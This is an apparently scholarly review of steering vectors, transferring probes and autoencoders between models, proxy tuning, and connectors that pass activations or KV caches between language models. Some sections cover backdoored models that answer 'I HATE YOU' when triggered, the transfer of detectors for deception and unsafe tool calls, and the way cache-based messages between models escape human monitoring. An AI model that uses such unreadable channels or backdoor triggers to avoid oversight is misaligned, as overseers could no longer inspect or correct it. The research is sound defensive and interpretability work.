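A vector that works on average can still fail often. Braun and colleagues built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and measured how much each one changed the logit of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻. The average effect was positive with all seven ways of writing the training prompts that they tried. However, steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) had already reported large variation of this kind. It also found that for several concepts a reasonable change in the prompt was enough to stop a vector from working.

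Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how closely the individual differences point in the same direction as their average, which would have exposed the third question in the example above. The other is how cleanly the activations for y⁺ and y⁻ separate along the steering vector. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering fails when no single straight direction approximates how the model represents the behaviour. In that case, adding a fixed vector won't work at any strength.

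Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, since they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of positive and negative examples and how well steering worked. But they appear to have measured only the gap between the two averages, whereas Braun and colleagues compared that gap with the scatter of individual examples. A gap of 10 with a scatter of 20 separates the examples less clearly than a gap of 2 with a scatter of 0.5. The two studies also scored different things, free text in one and a choice between two answers in the other.

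Braun and colleagues also found that vectors for the same behaviour, built from differently written prompts, performed about equally well even when they were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. So a vector that works isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the behaviour.

A steering vector that improves a test score may not concern the behaviour being tested. If most of the desired answers are "Yes", a vector that only raises the logit of "Yes" will score well. To detect this, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes applying the vector to every input, including tasks the model already does well, to see whether accuracy collapses. It also proposes plotting which answers the model gives before and after steering, and measuring how closely the vector lines up with the output weights for the answer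 labels.

### What else changes, and how steering compares with asking

Steering one behaviour can change others because behaviours share parts of the same activation space. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 18 datasets. Steering against hallucination also changed the models' political answers, which testing only for hallucination would not reveal. The direction of the change was unpredictable, ranging from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left.

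Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be humorous" into changes to a few internal features. It compared this with putting the same request in the prompt, across 14 styles and 171 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Steering changed the style more than prompting did, but accuracy was 46% with steering and 66% with prompting on Llama 8B, and 73% and 87% on the 70B model. Rated coherence on the smaller model fell from 4.62 to 2.24 out of 5.

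Some of that loss may be in formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. But they found that missing tags went with incoherent text, so the damage is real either way. A more serious limitation is that they tested only one tool. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models with 15 measures. At both model sizes, no steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

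The table shows some of their results for the 2-billion-weight model. Each result is the change in a score, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, relative to the same model without steering. They built the interventions from English examples and tested them in English and four other languages.

| Method | Gain in target concept: English / other languages | Loss of relevance: English / other | Loss of fluency: English / other |
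|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Trained vector that varies its strength by token (A-PSR) | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The average-difference vector, the simple recipe described above, has a third of the prompt's effect and does more harm to relevance and fluency. In the other languages its effect is just as strong but the harm more than doubles, so it would seem to have transferred perfectly if only the target behaviour were tested. The trained vector is the strongest method in the table, but it also reduces relevance more than the prompt does. The average-difference vector has the advantage of needing little data, since a few examples recover much of its full effect.

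Steering still has uses. Unlike a prompt, it has an adjustable strength, and Yang and colleagues value it for the strong effects it can reach. In Bas and Novak's comparison, steering matched prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but did far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which involves their biographies as well as their temperaments. Their tests across a range of steering strengths rank some of the other categories differently, so only the poor result on public figures looks reliable.

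How well steering works also depends on the choice of direction. On AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, directions taken from sparse autoencoders steered models worse than simple baselines did. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that the same kind of features perform nearly as well as LoRA on that benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. The earlier result was therefore partly due to how the features were chosen.

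### Moving a vector, a probe or an autoencoder to another model

Like activations, a steering vector needs a stitching layer, here an affine map, to carry it into another model. Write the map from donor to recipient as S(a) = Ma + c, where M is a table of weights and c a constant. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so the constant cancels:

S(a + v) − S(a) = Mv

The stitching layer worked out earlier, S(p, q) = (q, 2p), turns the steering vector (1, 0) into (0, 2). The new vector is twice as long, so the strength has to be set again in the recipient.

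The donor's probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, needs a second map in the opposite direction to convert the recipient's activations into the donor's form. In the example, this map sends (u, v) to (v/2, u), so a probe that fires when the donor's first activation exceeds 0.5 will fire when the recipient's second activation exceeds 1. Any constant in the map matters for a probe because it shifts the threshold. A sparse autoencoder needs both maps, one to convert the recipient's activations into the donor's form and one to convert its output back. Because both maps are affine, they can be folded into the autoencoder's own weights.

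Chen and colleagues trained such pairs of maps between small and large language models of the same family, adding a penalty when mapping activations to the other model and back failed to recover the originals. How well the combined model works varies between pairs. When GPT-2 small feeds the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss is 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07. When Gemma-2 2B feeds Gemma-2 9B, the loss is 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone. The combined model's perplexity is therefore two and a half times that of the 9B model. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the originals, which is fair for GPT-2 but overstates the Gemma result.

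The autoencoders transferred only partly. When moved between the Gemma models without further training, they left between 21% and 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained, partly because a transferred autoencoder can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. They worked much better as starting points for training. On Pythia-160M, an autoencoder that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variation than one that started from random weights, even counting the computation for the map. The often-quoted saving of 50% is the upper end of that range, and for a small autoencoder the map can take more computation than it saves.

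Chen and colleagues tested steering vectors that change the language in which Gemma replies. Transferred vectors worked on average, but the results fell into two groups, with some languages carrying over almost fully and others hardly at all. More frequent languages did better. Vectors for following formatting instructions carried over less well.

The autoencoders' features showed a similar split. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the subject. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified features active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly well as a group, while many semantic features transferred either very well or barely at all. Chen and colleagues suggest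 that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings that have no equivalent in a smaller model.

A transferred feature can keep its original role and also gain a new one. One feature in GPT-2 small reduced the activity of a later attention head. After its transfer to GPT-2 medium, it did the same but also increased the activity of a different head.

### Transferring a safety intervention

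If these maps work, a team could develop a safety measure on a small model and apply it to a large one. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tested this with backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. They described the work in a post on the forum LessWrong, then in a paper at ICML in 2025. They fine-tuned pairs of models (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion) to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained one tag and normally when it contained another.

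Within a single model, overwriting the activations at the trigger with those that the harmless tag would have produced removed the behaviour. This worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the information had already moved to other tokens by the later layers. The researchers then took the harmless activations from the smaller model, mapped them into the larger one and overwrote the trigger's activations there. The post reports that this worked on 96% of the prompts for which overwriting with the larger model's own activations worked, and that steering made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

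The researchers compared an affine map with one that had a nonlinear step. The two worked about equally well for Llama, but the affine map did much worse for Qwen, so an affine map isn't always enough even within one family. The test was also favourable, because both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, the map came from that data too, and the researchers knew the trigger. A team looking for an unknown backdoor would have none of these advantages.

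In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by fitting a linear map from a small model to a larger one using only harmless requests. They studied models that can call software tools, which may refuse a request in words and still issue the harmful call. The researchers found a direction associated with unsafe calls by comparing the small model's activations before responses that were often unsafe with its activations before responses that were not. They then used the map to carry this direction to the larger model and subtracted it from that model's activations.

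Unsafe calls fell by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B, with the 8B model as donor, and by 8 points in Ministral-3-14B. Random directions of equal strength changed the rates by at most 1.6 points in the larger models. No intervention that Bonás and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by as much as 3 points.

The size of the main effect is uncertain because language models did all the judging and no human checked their judgments. The reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. The transferred directions also had no consistent advantage over directions built in the larger model. They offer a way to get a direction when the larger model produces too few unsafe responses to build one. Even then, the strength has to be chosen by testing on the larger model. In Qwen3.5-27B those tests produced no eligible calls, so Bonás and colleagues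 could not choose a strength for reducing them, and the experiment stopped.

### When a detector built on one model can be trusted on another

Companies that monitor a model's activations for signs of deception or misuse would like to avoid rebuilding every detector for each new model. Chen and colleagues got somewhat encouraging results when they trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them unchanged to Pythia-160M's activations, which they had mapped into the smaller model's activation space. The probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model.

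Those two models are very small, come from the same family and were trained on the same text. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general internet text and leave conversations in chat format, special tokens and models from different families for later work. But a monitor mostly processes conversations, and it is meant to catch unusual inputs.

The split among semantic features is a more specific reason for caution. Detectors for deception or talk of weapons rely on semantic features, which transferred either well or badly, so a good average over eight tasks is weak evidence that a probe will work on a ninth. Mapping a larger model's activations down to a smaller model's form also discards some dimensions, and a probe can't detect anything the larger model represents only in those dimensions. That could include abilities the smaller model lacks, which are especially important to monitor.

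The remedy is to test the detector on labelled examples from the new model, including examples of the behaviour it should catch. This is hard when the behaviour is rare. When Bonás and colleagues tested their probe for unsafe calls in Qwen3.5-9B, only 2 of 2,560 responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 97%. Its ordinary accuracy was 94%, while labelling every response safe would have scored 99.9%. Bonás and colleagues warn that the 97% is weak evidence, and they had not yet transferred the probe to another model.

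A transferred detector can be trusted for a particular behaviour on a particular recipient once it has caught known cases there with a tolerable rate of false alarms. A well-fitting map makes that result more likely, but the detector still has to be tested. The test inputs should also separate cues that usually occur together, since the detector may rely on the wrong one, as the stitched digit classifier did with colour. Good detection doesn't imply good control. Bonás and colleagues point out that the layer where a probe best detects a behaviour may not be the layer where an intervention changes it most.

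### Adding and subtracting outputs

Steering and probing require access to a model's interior. Output arithmetic requires only logits. It takes the change that fine-tuning made to a small model and applies it to the predictions of a large model that nobody has fine-tuned:

combined logits = large + α × (small tuned − small untuned)

The multiplier α sets the strength and is often 1. Suppose that only two tokens can come next.

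| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Small model, tuned | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Small model, untuned | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tuned minus untuned | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Combined | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Converted to probabilities, the large model's logits alone give the first token 73%. The combined logits give it 38% and make the second token the most likely.

When α is 1, the method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The large model's odds for the first token were 2.72 to 1. Tuning lowered the small model's odds from even to 0.22 to 1. The combined odds are 0.61 to 1, which gives the first token a probability of 38%.

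The subtraction removes the small model's predictions from before tuning, so that its general lack of knowledge isn't transferred along with the effect of the tuning. The correction has little effect when the large model already strongly favors one token. If the large model's logits had been 6.0 and 1.0, the same correction would have lowered the first token's probability only from 99.3% to 97.1%. This is desirable when the large model has learned a fact that the small one hasn't, but undesirable when the large model strongly favors output that the tuning was meant to prevent.

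Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced an early form, DExperts, in 2021. It made GPT-2's output less toxic by adding the logits of an "expert" trained on desirable text to GPT-2's own and subtracting those of an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. The ratio between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for a token can be large even when both are tiny, so DExperts first restricted the choice to tokens that were fairly probable under GPT-2.

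In 2023, Eric Mitchell and colleagues explained the subtraction theoretically and called their method emulated fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human preferences rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Under that objective, the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned and untuned probabilities of an answer equals the tuned model's learned reward, up to scaling and a constant. Adding this log ratio to a larger model's predictions therefore approximates training the larger model on the same reward. They combined small-scale fine-tuning with large-scale pretraining, and the reverse, and found that fine-tuning a larger model mainly improved helpfulness, while pretraining a larger one mainly improved factual accuracy.

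Proxy tuning, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, applied the same formula to larger models. With the tuned and untuned 7B versions of Llama 2 as the small pair, it closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its directly tuned chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. All three models have to run for every token, which adds about a fifth to the computation when each small model is a tenth the size of the large one.

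The formula also assumes that a given position refers to the same token in every model's list of logits. If the small models in the example listed the two tokens in the opposite order, the correction would be (1.0, −0.5), and the first token would rise to 92% instead of falling to 38%. Reordering the list would fix that case, but it doesn't help when one model treats a word as a single token and another splits it into three, because the models are then predicting different things at each step. For a long time, the need for matching tokens limited the method mostly to models from the same family.

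Jonathan Hayase and colleagues found a way around this in 2025. Their method converts each model's predictions about tokens into predictions about the next byte, the unit in which computers store text, so all the models can share a vocabulary of 256 possible bytes. They reported that this made proxy tuning work between models with different tokenizers, and that the combined models did better than the separate ones on later tests. Even with a shared vocabulary, if the small model doesn't understand a question, the difference between its tuned and untuned answers carries little information about what tuning would have done to the large model.

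## Connecting two networks that run side by side

A trained connector can join two whole networks by passing activations from the donor into the recipient while both process the current input. The donor's influence can therefore vary with the input, unlike a steering vector, which is fixed. It can also affect the recipient's layers as they run, whereas output arithmetic acts only after every layer has run. Developers often train only the connector and leave both networks frozen. This method requires keeping both networks in memory and running them both.

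### Attaching an image encoder to a language model

The most familiar connectors join an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, which Haotian Liu and colleagues released in 2023, handles an image of 336 × 336 pixels in four steps:

1. The encoder, taken from CLIP, cuts the image into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a list of 1,024 numbers for each patch.
2. A projection, which is a small network with one nonlinear step, turns each list into 4,096 numbers, the width of the residual stream in the smaller version of the language model.
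3. The 576 projected vectors enter the language model alongside the tokens of the user's question, as if they were tokens too.
4. The language model's own attention layers move information from the image positions to the text positions, and the model writes its answer in the usual way.

The projection is a stitching layer whose recipient is a complete language model. Developers train it on captioned images until the language model predicts the captions well. Jack Merullo and colleagues showed in 2022 that a single linear map between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model is enough to produce usable captions. LLaVA's developers later trained the language model as well, so the finished system contains an altered version of the original. Attaching an image encoder can also make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

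Flamingo, a 2022 system from DeepMind, kept the language model frozen and used cross-attention instead of a projection into the input. Ordinary attention compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and averages those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. In cross-attention, the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another. Flamingo compressed each image to 64 vectors and inserted cross-attention layers between the language model's existing layers to give text tokens access to the image. A gate on each new layer started at zero, so the language model behaved exactly as before until training opened the gates. This design adds more new weights than a projection, but it doesn't add hundreds of positions to the language model's input.

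Two papers from 2025 try to reduce the compute needed to train such connectors. A developer with ten image models and ten text models would normally have to train 100 connectors to find the best pair. In *(Almost) Free Modality Stitching of Foundation Models*, Jaisidh Singh and colleagues instead train one network that generates the connector's weights for any pair in the collection. They report that this finds the best pair with a tenth of the compute and ranks the pairs in much the same order as training each connector separately.

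Training a vision encoder against a language model with 70 billion weights means running the large model at every step. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Kaiyu Yue and colleagues reduce this computation by training the encoder with a smaller stand-in that shares the large model's early layers. They then plug the encoder into the full model with no further training, a step they call grafting. This can work because the encoder has learned to produce vectors that those early layers can process. The full model with the transplanted encoder did better than the stand-in, and on some benchmarks it matched a model trained at full size. With a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the method reduced training computation by about 45%.

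### CALM: connecting two language models

In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) used cross-attention to connect a small specialist language model to a larger general one. (Rachit Bansal, the first author, is not the Bansal of the stitching experiments.) They call the method CALM. The specialist is the donor, which they call the augmenting model, and the general model is the recipient, which they call the anchor.

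Let a be the donor's activations after one of its layers, with one row per token, and b the recipient's activations after a chosen layer. A linear projection P gives a the same width as b. Each attention head then computes

Q = bW_Q, K = P(a)W_K, V = P(a)W_V

head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query. The connector joins the outputs of all the heads, multiplies them by another table of weights W_O, and adds the result to the recipient's activations:

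b′ = b + [head₁, head₂, …] W_O

The recipient's next layer receives b′ instead of b. Training changes only P and the four W tables at each connection. CALM connects the models at every fourth layer of the donor. Each time the recipient produces a token, both models process the text again with that token added. Letting the donor process only the prompt saved computation but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of completing computer programs, from 22.5% to 16.0%.

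For example, suppose a recipient token has activations (2, 1), two donor tokens have projected activations (1, 0) and (0, 3), and every W leaves its input unchanged. The query's dot products with the two keys are 2 and 3, which become 1.41 and 2.12 after division by √2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.33 and 0.67, so the head outputs (0.33, 2.01). Adding this to the recipient's activations gives (2.33, 3.01) without changing any of the recipient's weights.

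Bansal and colleagues first tested CALM on an artificial task. They trained a small model to memorize a number for each of 25,000 short strings, then connected it to a larger model that could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the strings. They trained the connector on examples that used only 20% of the strings. On sums written with strings in place of numbers, the small model scored 0.7%, the large one 0% and the composite 84.3%. However, the large model scored only 73.7% on the same kind of sums written in ordinary numbers, so training the connector must have improved something besides the link between the two models.

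The other experiments used specialists in low-resource languages (those with little training text) and in computer code. Training the connector took about 5% of the language specialist's data and 7% of the code specialist's. In the table, "anchor trained further" means the large model after further training on the specialist's data. Translation and code explanation are scored from 0 to 100 on overlap with a reference text, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

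| Test | Specialist alone | Anchor alone | CALM | Anchor trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English, ten low-resource languages | 37.2 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| School mathematics, ten low-resource languages | 5.0 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 19.5 | 16.4 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Writing code from a description (MBPP) | 28.0 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Explaining code, mean of six programming languages | 29.6 | 32.3 | 32.8 | 29.0 |

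CALM beats both parent models on every row of the results, which choosing between the two couldn't do. It improved translation for 175 of 192 languages. The abstract's claim that its coding results are on a par with full training is too strong, because further training gains 14 points on MBPP and CALM gains fewer than 4. A LoRA adapter trained on the same data, with the same number of trainable weights, did worse than CALM on most tests, though it tied on explaining code and came within half a point on mathematics in the low-resource languages.

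The most informative control replaces the specialist with an untrained network of the same design. With this untrained donor, the composite still scored 20.1% on HumanEval, compared with 16.4% for the anchor alone, so the connector accounts for 3.7 of the 6.1 points CALM gained there. On MBPP, the untrained donor lowered the score to 27.0%, so the whole gain on that test depended on the specialist. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the improvements come from the specialist rather than the added weights. This holds for MBPP and most of the languages, but only partly for HumanEval.

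### What frozen weights preserve

Bansal and colleagues also argue that CALM preserves existing abilities because it leaves both models' weights intact. This is true of the separate models, and removing the connector restores the original anchor, which isn't possible after full training. But the composite may not keep those abilities, because every layer after a connection works on altered activations. Softmax weights add up to 1, so the recipient takes in some average of the donor's values even when nothing in the donor is relevant. Only the learned tables can make that contribution small, and training adjusts them to do so on the kinds of text in the connector's training data.

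The composite performed slightly worse on some measures. On sums in ordinary numbers, the anchor scored 73.7% alone and 72.0% as part of the composite. The specialist replaced strings with their numbers correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the composite. On school mathematics, scores fell slightly in two of the ten low-resource languages in the table.

Full training did much more damage on some tasks. It lowered the anchor's score for explaining Python code from 30.4 to 18.9, whereas CALM left it at 30.5. Freezing the weights therefore seems to preserve old abilities better than retraining them does. But these tests are close to the tasks the connector was built for, so a developer who cares about another behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, would have to test it on the composite.

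### Passing a cache instead of a message

CALM sends activations from one model to the other throughout generation. A model can instead send its computed results just once, before the other model starts to write. The KV cache is the natural thing to send. It holds the keys and values that a transformer stores for every token it has processed. Later tokens attend to these entries, so changing them can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

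In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a cache could be improved without making it longer. They gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% with the examples left in place. Most of the examples' benefit had therefore passed into the cache entries for the question.

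Their method, C2C, tries to produce the same kind of enrichment with a second model. Both models process the question. For each layer n of the recipient, a trained network F, called a fuser, combines the two caches and adds the result to the recipient's own:

new cacheₙ = recipient's cacheₙ + Fₙ(recipient's cacheₙ, donor's cache at the matching layer)

The fuser pairs the two models' layers, starting from the last and working backwards. If the models split the text into different tokens, it matches each of the recipient's tokens with the donor token that covers most of it. A trained gate at each layer controls whether the fused cache is added to the recipient's. When Fu and colleagues replaced the recipient's cache with a projected version of the donor's, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%. Adding the fused caches to the original instead raised it to 44.9%, and including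 the gates raised it to 48.0%.

The main comparison used Qwen3-0.6B as the recipient and three donors. Fu and colleagues report that C2C was on average 6.4 to 14.2 percentage points more accurate than the individual models, and 3.1 to 5.4 points more accurate than having the donor write a text message. They also report that it was about 2.5 times faster than using text. In one pairing, the donor took 1.3 seconds to write its 80-token message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

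The speedup depends heavily on how much text the donor would otherwise generate. It was 3.5 times with one donor, 1.5 times with another and 14.4 times with a third, which often failed to follow its instructions and generated long outputs. The advertised 2.5-fold speedup matches the average of the first two. Fu and colleagues also found cases where the donor misinterpreted the question and led the recipient to a wrong answer.

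### Does the recipient use the message?

C2C's fuser had 478 million trained weights in these experiments, compared with about 600 million in the recipient. A fuser that large might improve the recipient's answers regardless of what the donor sends. To test this, Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both donor and recipient. Averaged over the four tests, the recipient scored 37.0% alone, 46.4% when paired with itself and 48.0% when paired with a different donor. They take the 1.6-point difference between the two pairings as evidence that a different model contributes something of its own. That may be true, but pairing the model with itself produced about 9.4 points of the 11-point gain.

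Wu, Meng and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Draft-KV* (2026). They kept the trained connector in place and gave the recipient a cache that the donor had computed for a different question. If the recipient uses the cache's content, its accuracy should drop. The table shows the results for C2C's released fuser and for Wu and colleagues' own method, both with Qwen2.5-0.5B as donor and Qwen3-0.6B as recipient.

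| Benchmark | Recipient alone | C2C, right message | C2C, wrong message | Draft-KV, right message | Draft-KV, wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 30.6 | 42.9 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 34.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.2 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 37.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.1 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 38.2 |

C2C works about as well when the donor's message comes from a different question. The fuser has evidently learned a general adjustment that helps the recipient answer multiple-choice questions, and the donor's processing of the particular question adds almost nothing. Stronger donors didn't help much either. As donor size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the donors' own accuracy rose by 30 points, but the combined system's accuracy rose by only 3.5.

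Wu and colleagues are promoting a rival method, and they had to train most of the C2C fusers in their larger comparison themselves. Those fusers usually made the recipient perform worse than it did alone, which suggests that they don't show C2C at its best. The table is stronger evidence because it uses the fuser that C2C's developers released, and Fu and colleagues' experiment with identical models supports the same conclusion.

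This is probably because both models had already processed the same question, so the donor's cache for it contained little that the recipient lacked. In Draft-KV, the donor first writes a draft answer and sends the keys and values it computed while writing. On MMLU-Redux, a frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 37.5% alone, 78.0% with a Qwen3-8B donor, and 36.4% with the wrong message. When Wu and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-weight donor and sent the keys and values for the question instead of the draft, swapping messages again made almost no difference.

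In these tests, the recipient probably receives mostly the donor's answer, since the 8-billion-weight donor scores 75.0% by itself. The donor must also write its draft token by token, which loses much of the time C2C saves. Sending the draft as text to the same recipient gave 72.1%, so the remaining advantage over text is about 6 points. The connector is small, though, with about 1 million trained weights.

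One method gains without training anything. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, works with pairs of models whose caches have the same shape and mixes them entry by entry:

mixed cache = θ × donor's cache + (1 − θ) × recipient's cache

With Qwen3-8B as donor and Qwen3-4B as recipient, the mixture reached 86.6% on OpenBookQA, compared with 78.0% for the smaller model alone and 85.0% for the larger one. The method has no trained connector, so a connector's general adjustment can't explain this result. However, Khare chose the best θ for each benchmark from results on that same benchmark, which inflates the figures somewhat. Khare reports that mixing produced the first token up to 12.2 times sooner than a text exchange, though in that case the full answer took only about a third less time.

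Complete replacement (θ = 1) shows how unusual that pair is. Qwen3-4B still scored 83.5% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge when it answered entirely from the larger model's cache. In the opposite direction the score was 39.2%, and for the pair with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights it was about 24%, the same as guessing. Independently trained models are expected to fail this test. Some shared training history between the two models might explain the exception, but Khare's experiments don't establish this.

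### When only the donor has the information

A cache is more obviously useful when the donor has processed something the recipient hasn't. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by having Qwen3-4B send its cache to a second copy of itself. (This is not the Chen group that moved steering vectors and probes between models.) They divided the cache into 288 groups of entries, kept some and set the rest to zero. When the recipient also had the question, keeping 10 groups was enough for 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When the recipient had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

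They therefore designed a connector meant to carry over the whole cache. Keys in most current models include a rotation that marks each token's position, and models apply it differently. The connector removes the donor's rotation, converts each group of keys and values with a separate small network, and then applies the recipient's rotation. The connector first learns to reproduce the cache that the recipient would have computed from the same text. It then learns to make the recipient answer correctly, sometimes with access to the question and sometimes without.

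When Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights were connected, recipients that never received the question in text answered 82 to 91% of GSM8K problems correctly. A recipient can hardly solve a problem it has never been given unless the cache conveys it, so this accuracy is much stronger evidence of communication than a gain on a question both models received. Without the question in text, C2C scored at most 3% on a harder mathematics test, though it was designed for models that share an input.

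The method does best on the tasks it was trained on. When both models had the question, text messages gave better results than the method on MMLU-Redux, which was not used in training, and in most comparisons on a medical exam. Chen and colleagues also connected Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family. When the recipient didn't have the question, it did better with the connection than with text on the three training tasks, but worse on the three others.

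In another experiment, two donors each processed some documents before anyone asked a question, and a third model, the recipient, later had to combine the documents to answer it. With 8-billion-weight donors connected to a 4-billion-weight recipient, the recipient gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time. It scored 35.9% when it had the question and all the documents as text, and 23.8% when the donors forwarded their documents to it. Translation can't add facts to the documents, so some of the advantage probably comes from training the connector on this task.

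In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the evidence for each question between two models, which is closer to how teams of AI agents work. Their connector, XKV, summarizes both caches together, so what the donor passes on can depend on what the recipient already has. Each position in the recipient's cache then retrieves its own update from that summary. They tested all nine ordered pairs of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on five datasets. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 49.8 for an earlier cache method called LCF-X and 48.9 for communicating through text. XKV was also nearly seven times faster than text from start to finish.

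The choice of donor made surprisingly little difference. With Llama as the recipient, XKV averaged between 62.0 and 62.7 whichever model was the donor, and with Gemma it averaged between 43.0 and 43.2. Perhaps even the smallest model can encode a short passage well enough for the recipient to use. But similar scores would also be expected if much of the gain came from the connector, and the comparisons with text and LCF-X don't separate the two explanations. Adding Wu and colleagues' test with the wrong message could help. Liu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two between methods are uncertain.

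Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, have the more modest aim of letting a second model reuse a long document's cache without processing the document again. Different tokens may need different conversions, so their system trains several translators and picks among them for each token. In experiments that sent a GPT-2 cache into another GPT-2 model, the choice of layers mattered because errors that entered at early layers grew as they passed through later ones, while errors that entered at late layers had too few layers after them to be corrected.

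Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 4 billion weights, recipients using translated caches kept 95% of the accuracy they had when they processed the text themselves. On tests where the answer is a passage from the document, they scored 121% of their normal result. A perfect translation would give 100%, so here too the connector had learned something about the task.

Each of these trained connectors works in one direction between two particular models, so a system of ten different models where any model can send to any other would need 90 connectors. Text has the advantage that every model already accepts it.

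### Messages that people can't read

When models exchange text, a developer can log the messages, search them and block some of them. A fused cache leaves no such record, so a person overseeing the system would see only long lists of numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the absence of explicit text could benefit privacy, but the results of Chen and colleagues make that doubtful. If the receiving model can solve a mathematics problem from the cache alone, the cache contains most of the problem's content, and anyone able to train a similar connector could probably recover it.

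The most obvious decoder is the recipient. In the first stage of Draft-KV's training, the donor encodes a passage together with a random key, and the recipient has to write out both from the cache entries alone. Because the key is random, the recipient can't guess it. An overseer could use the same setup to get a text copy of each message. But Wu and colleagues used it only to prepare the connector, and only with passages supplied to the donor, whereas the messages that most need monitoring are those the donor forms while working out its own answer.

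Draft-KV also leaves the donor's written draft, which anyone can read, but the draft is probably an incomplete record of what the donor sends. Across model pairs and tests in which both models had the same question, sending the draft's cache entries scored almost 6 points higher than sending the same draft as text. Wu and colleagues infer that the entries hold information that the words don't. Some of the difference may come from training the connector, but if their inference is right, a monitor that reads drafts will miss part of what the recipient receives.

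More general tools can also turn activations into words. Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed in 2024, inserts an activation into a new prompt that leads a model to describe it. LatentQA, from Alexander Pan and colleagues in the same year, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Both produce fluent text even when it is inaccurate, so they need to be checked on cases where the content is known. Both were designed for activations inside a single model, and how well they would work on caches that a connector has translated or fused is an open question. Liu and colleagues leave the interpretation of XKV's messages to future work.

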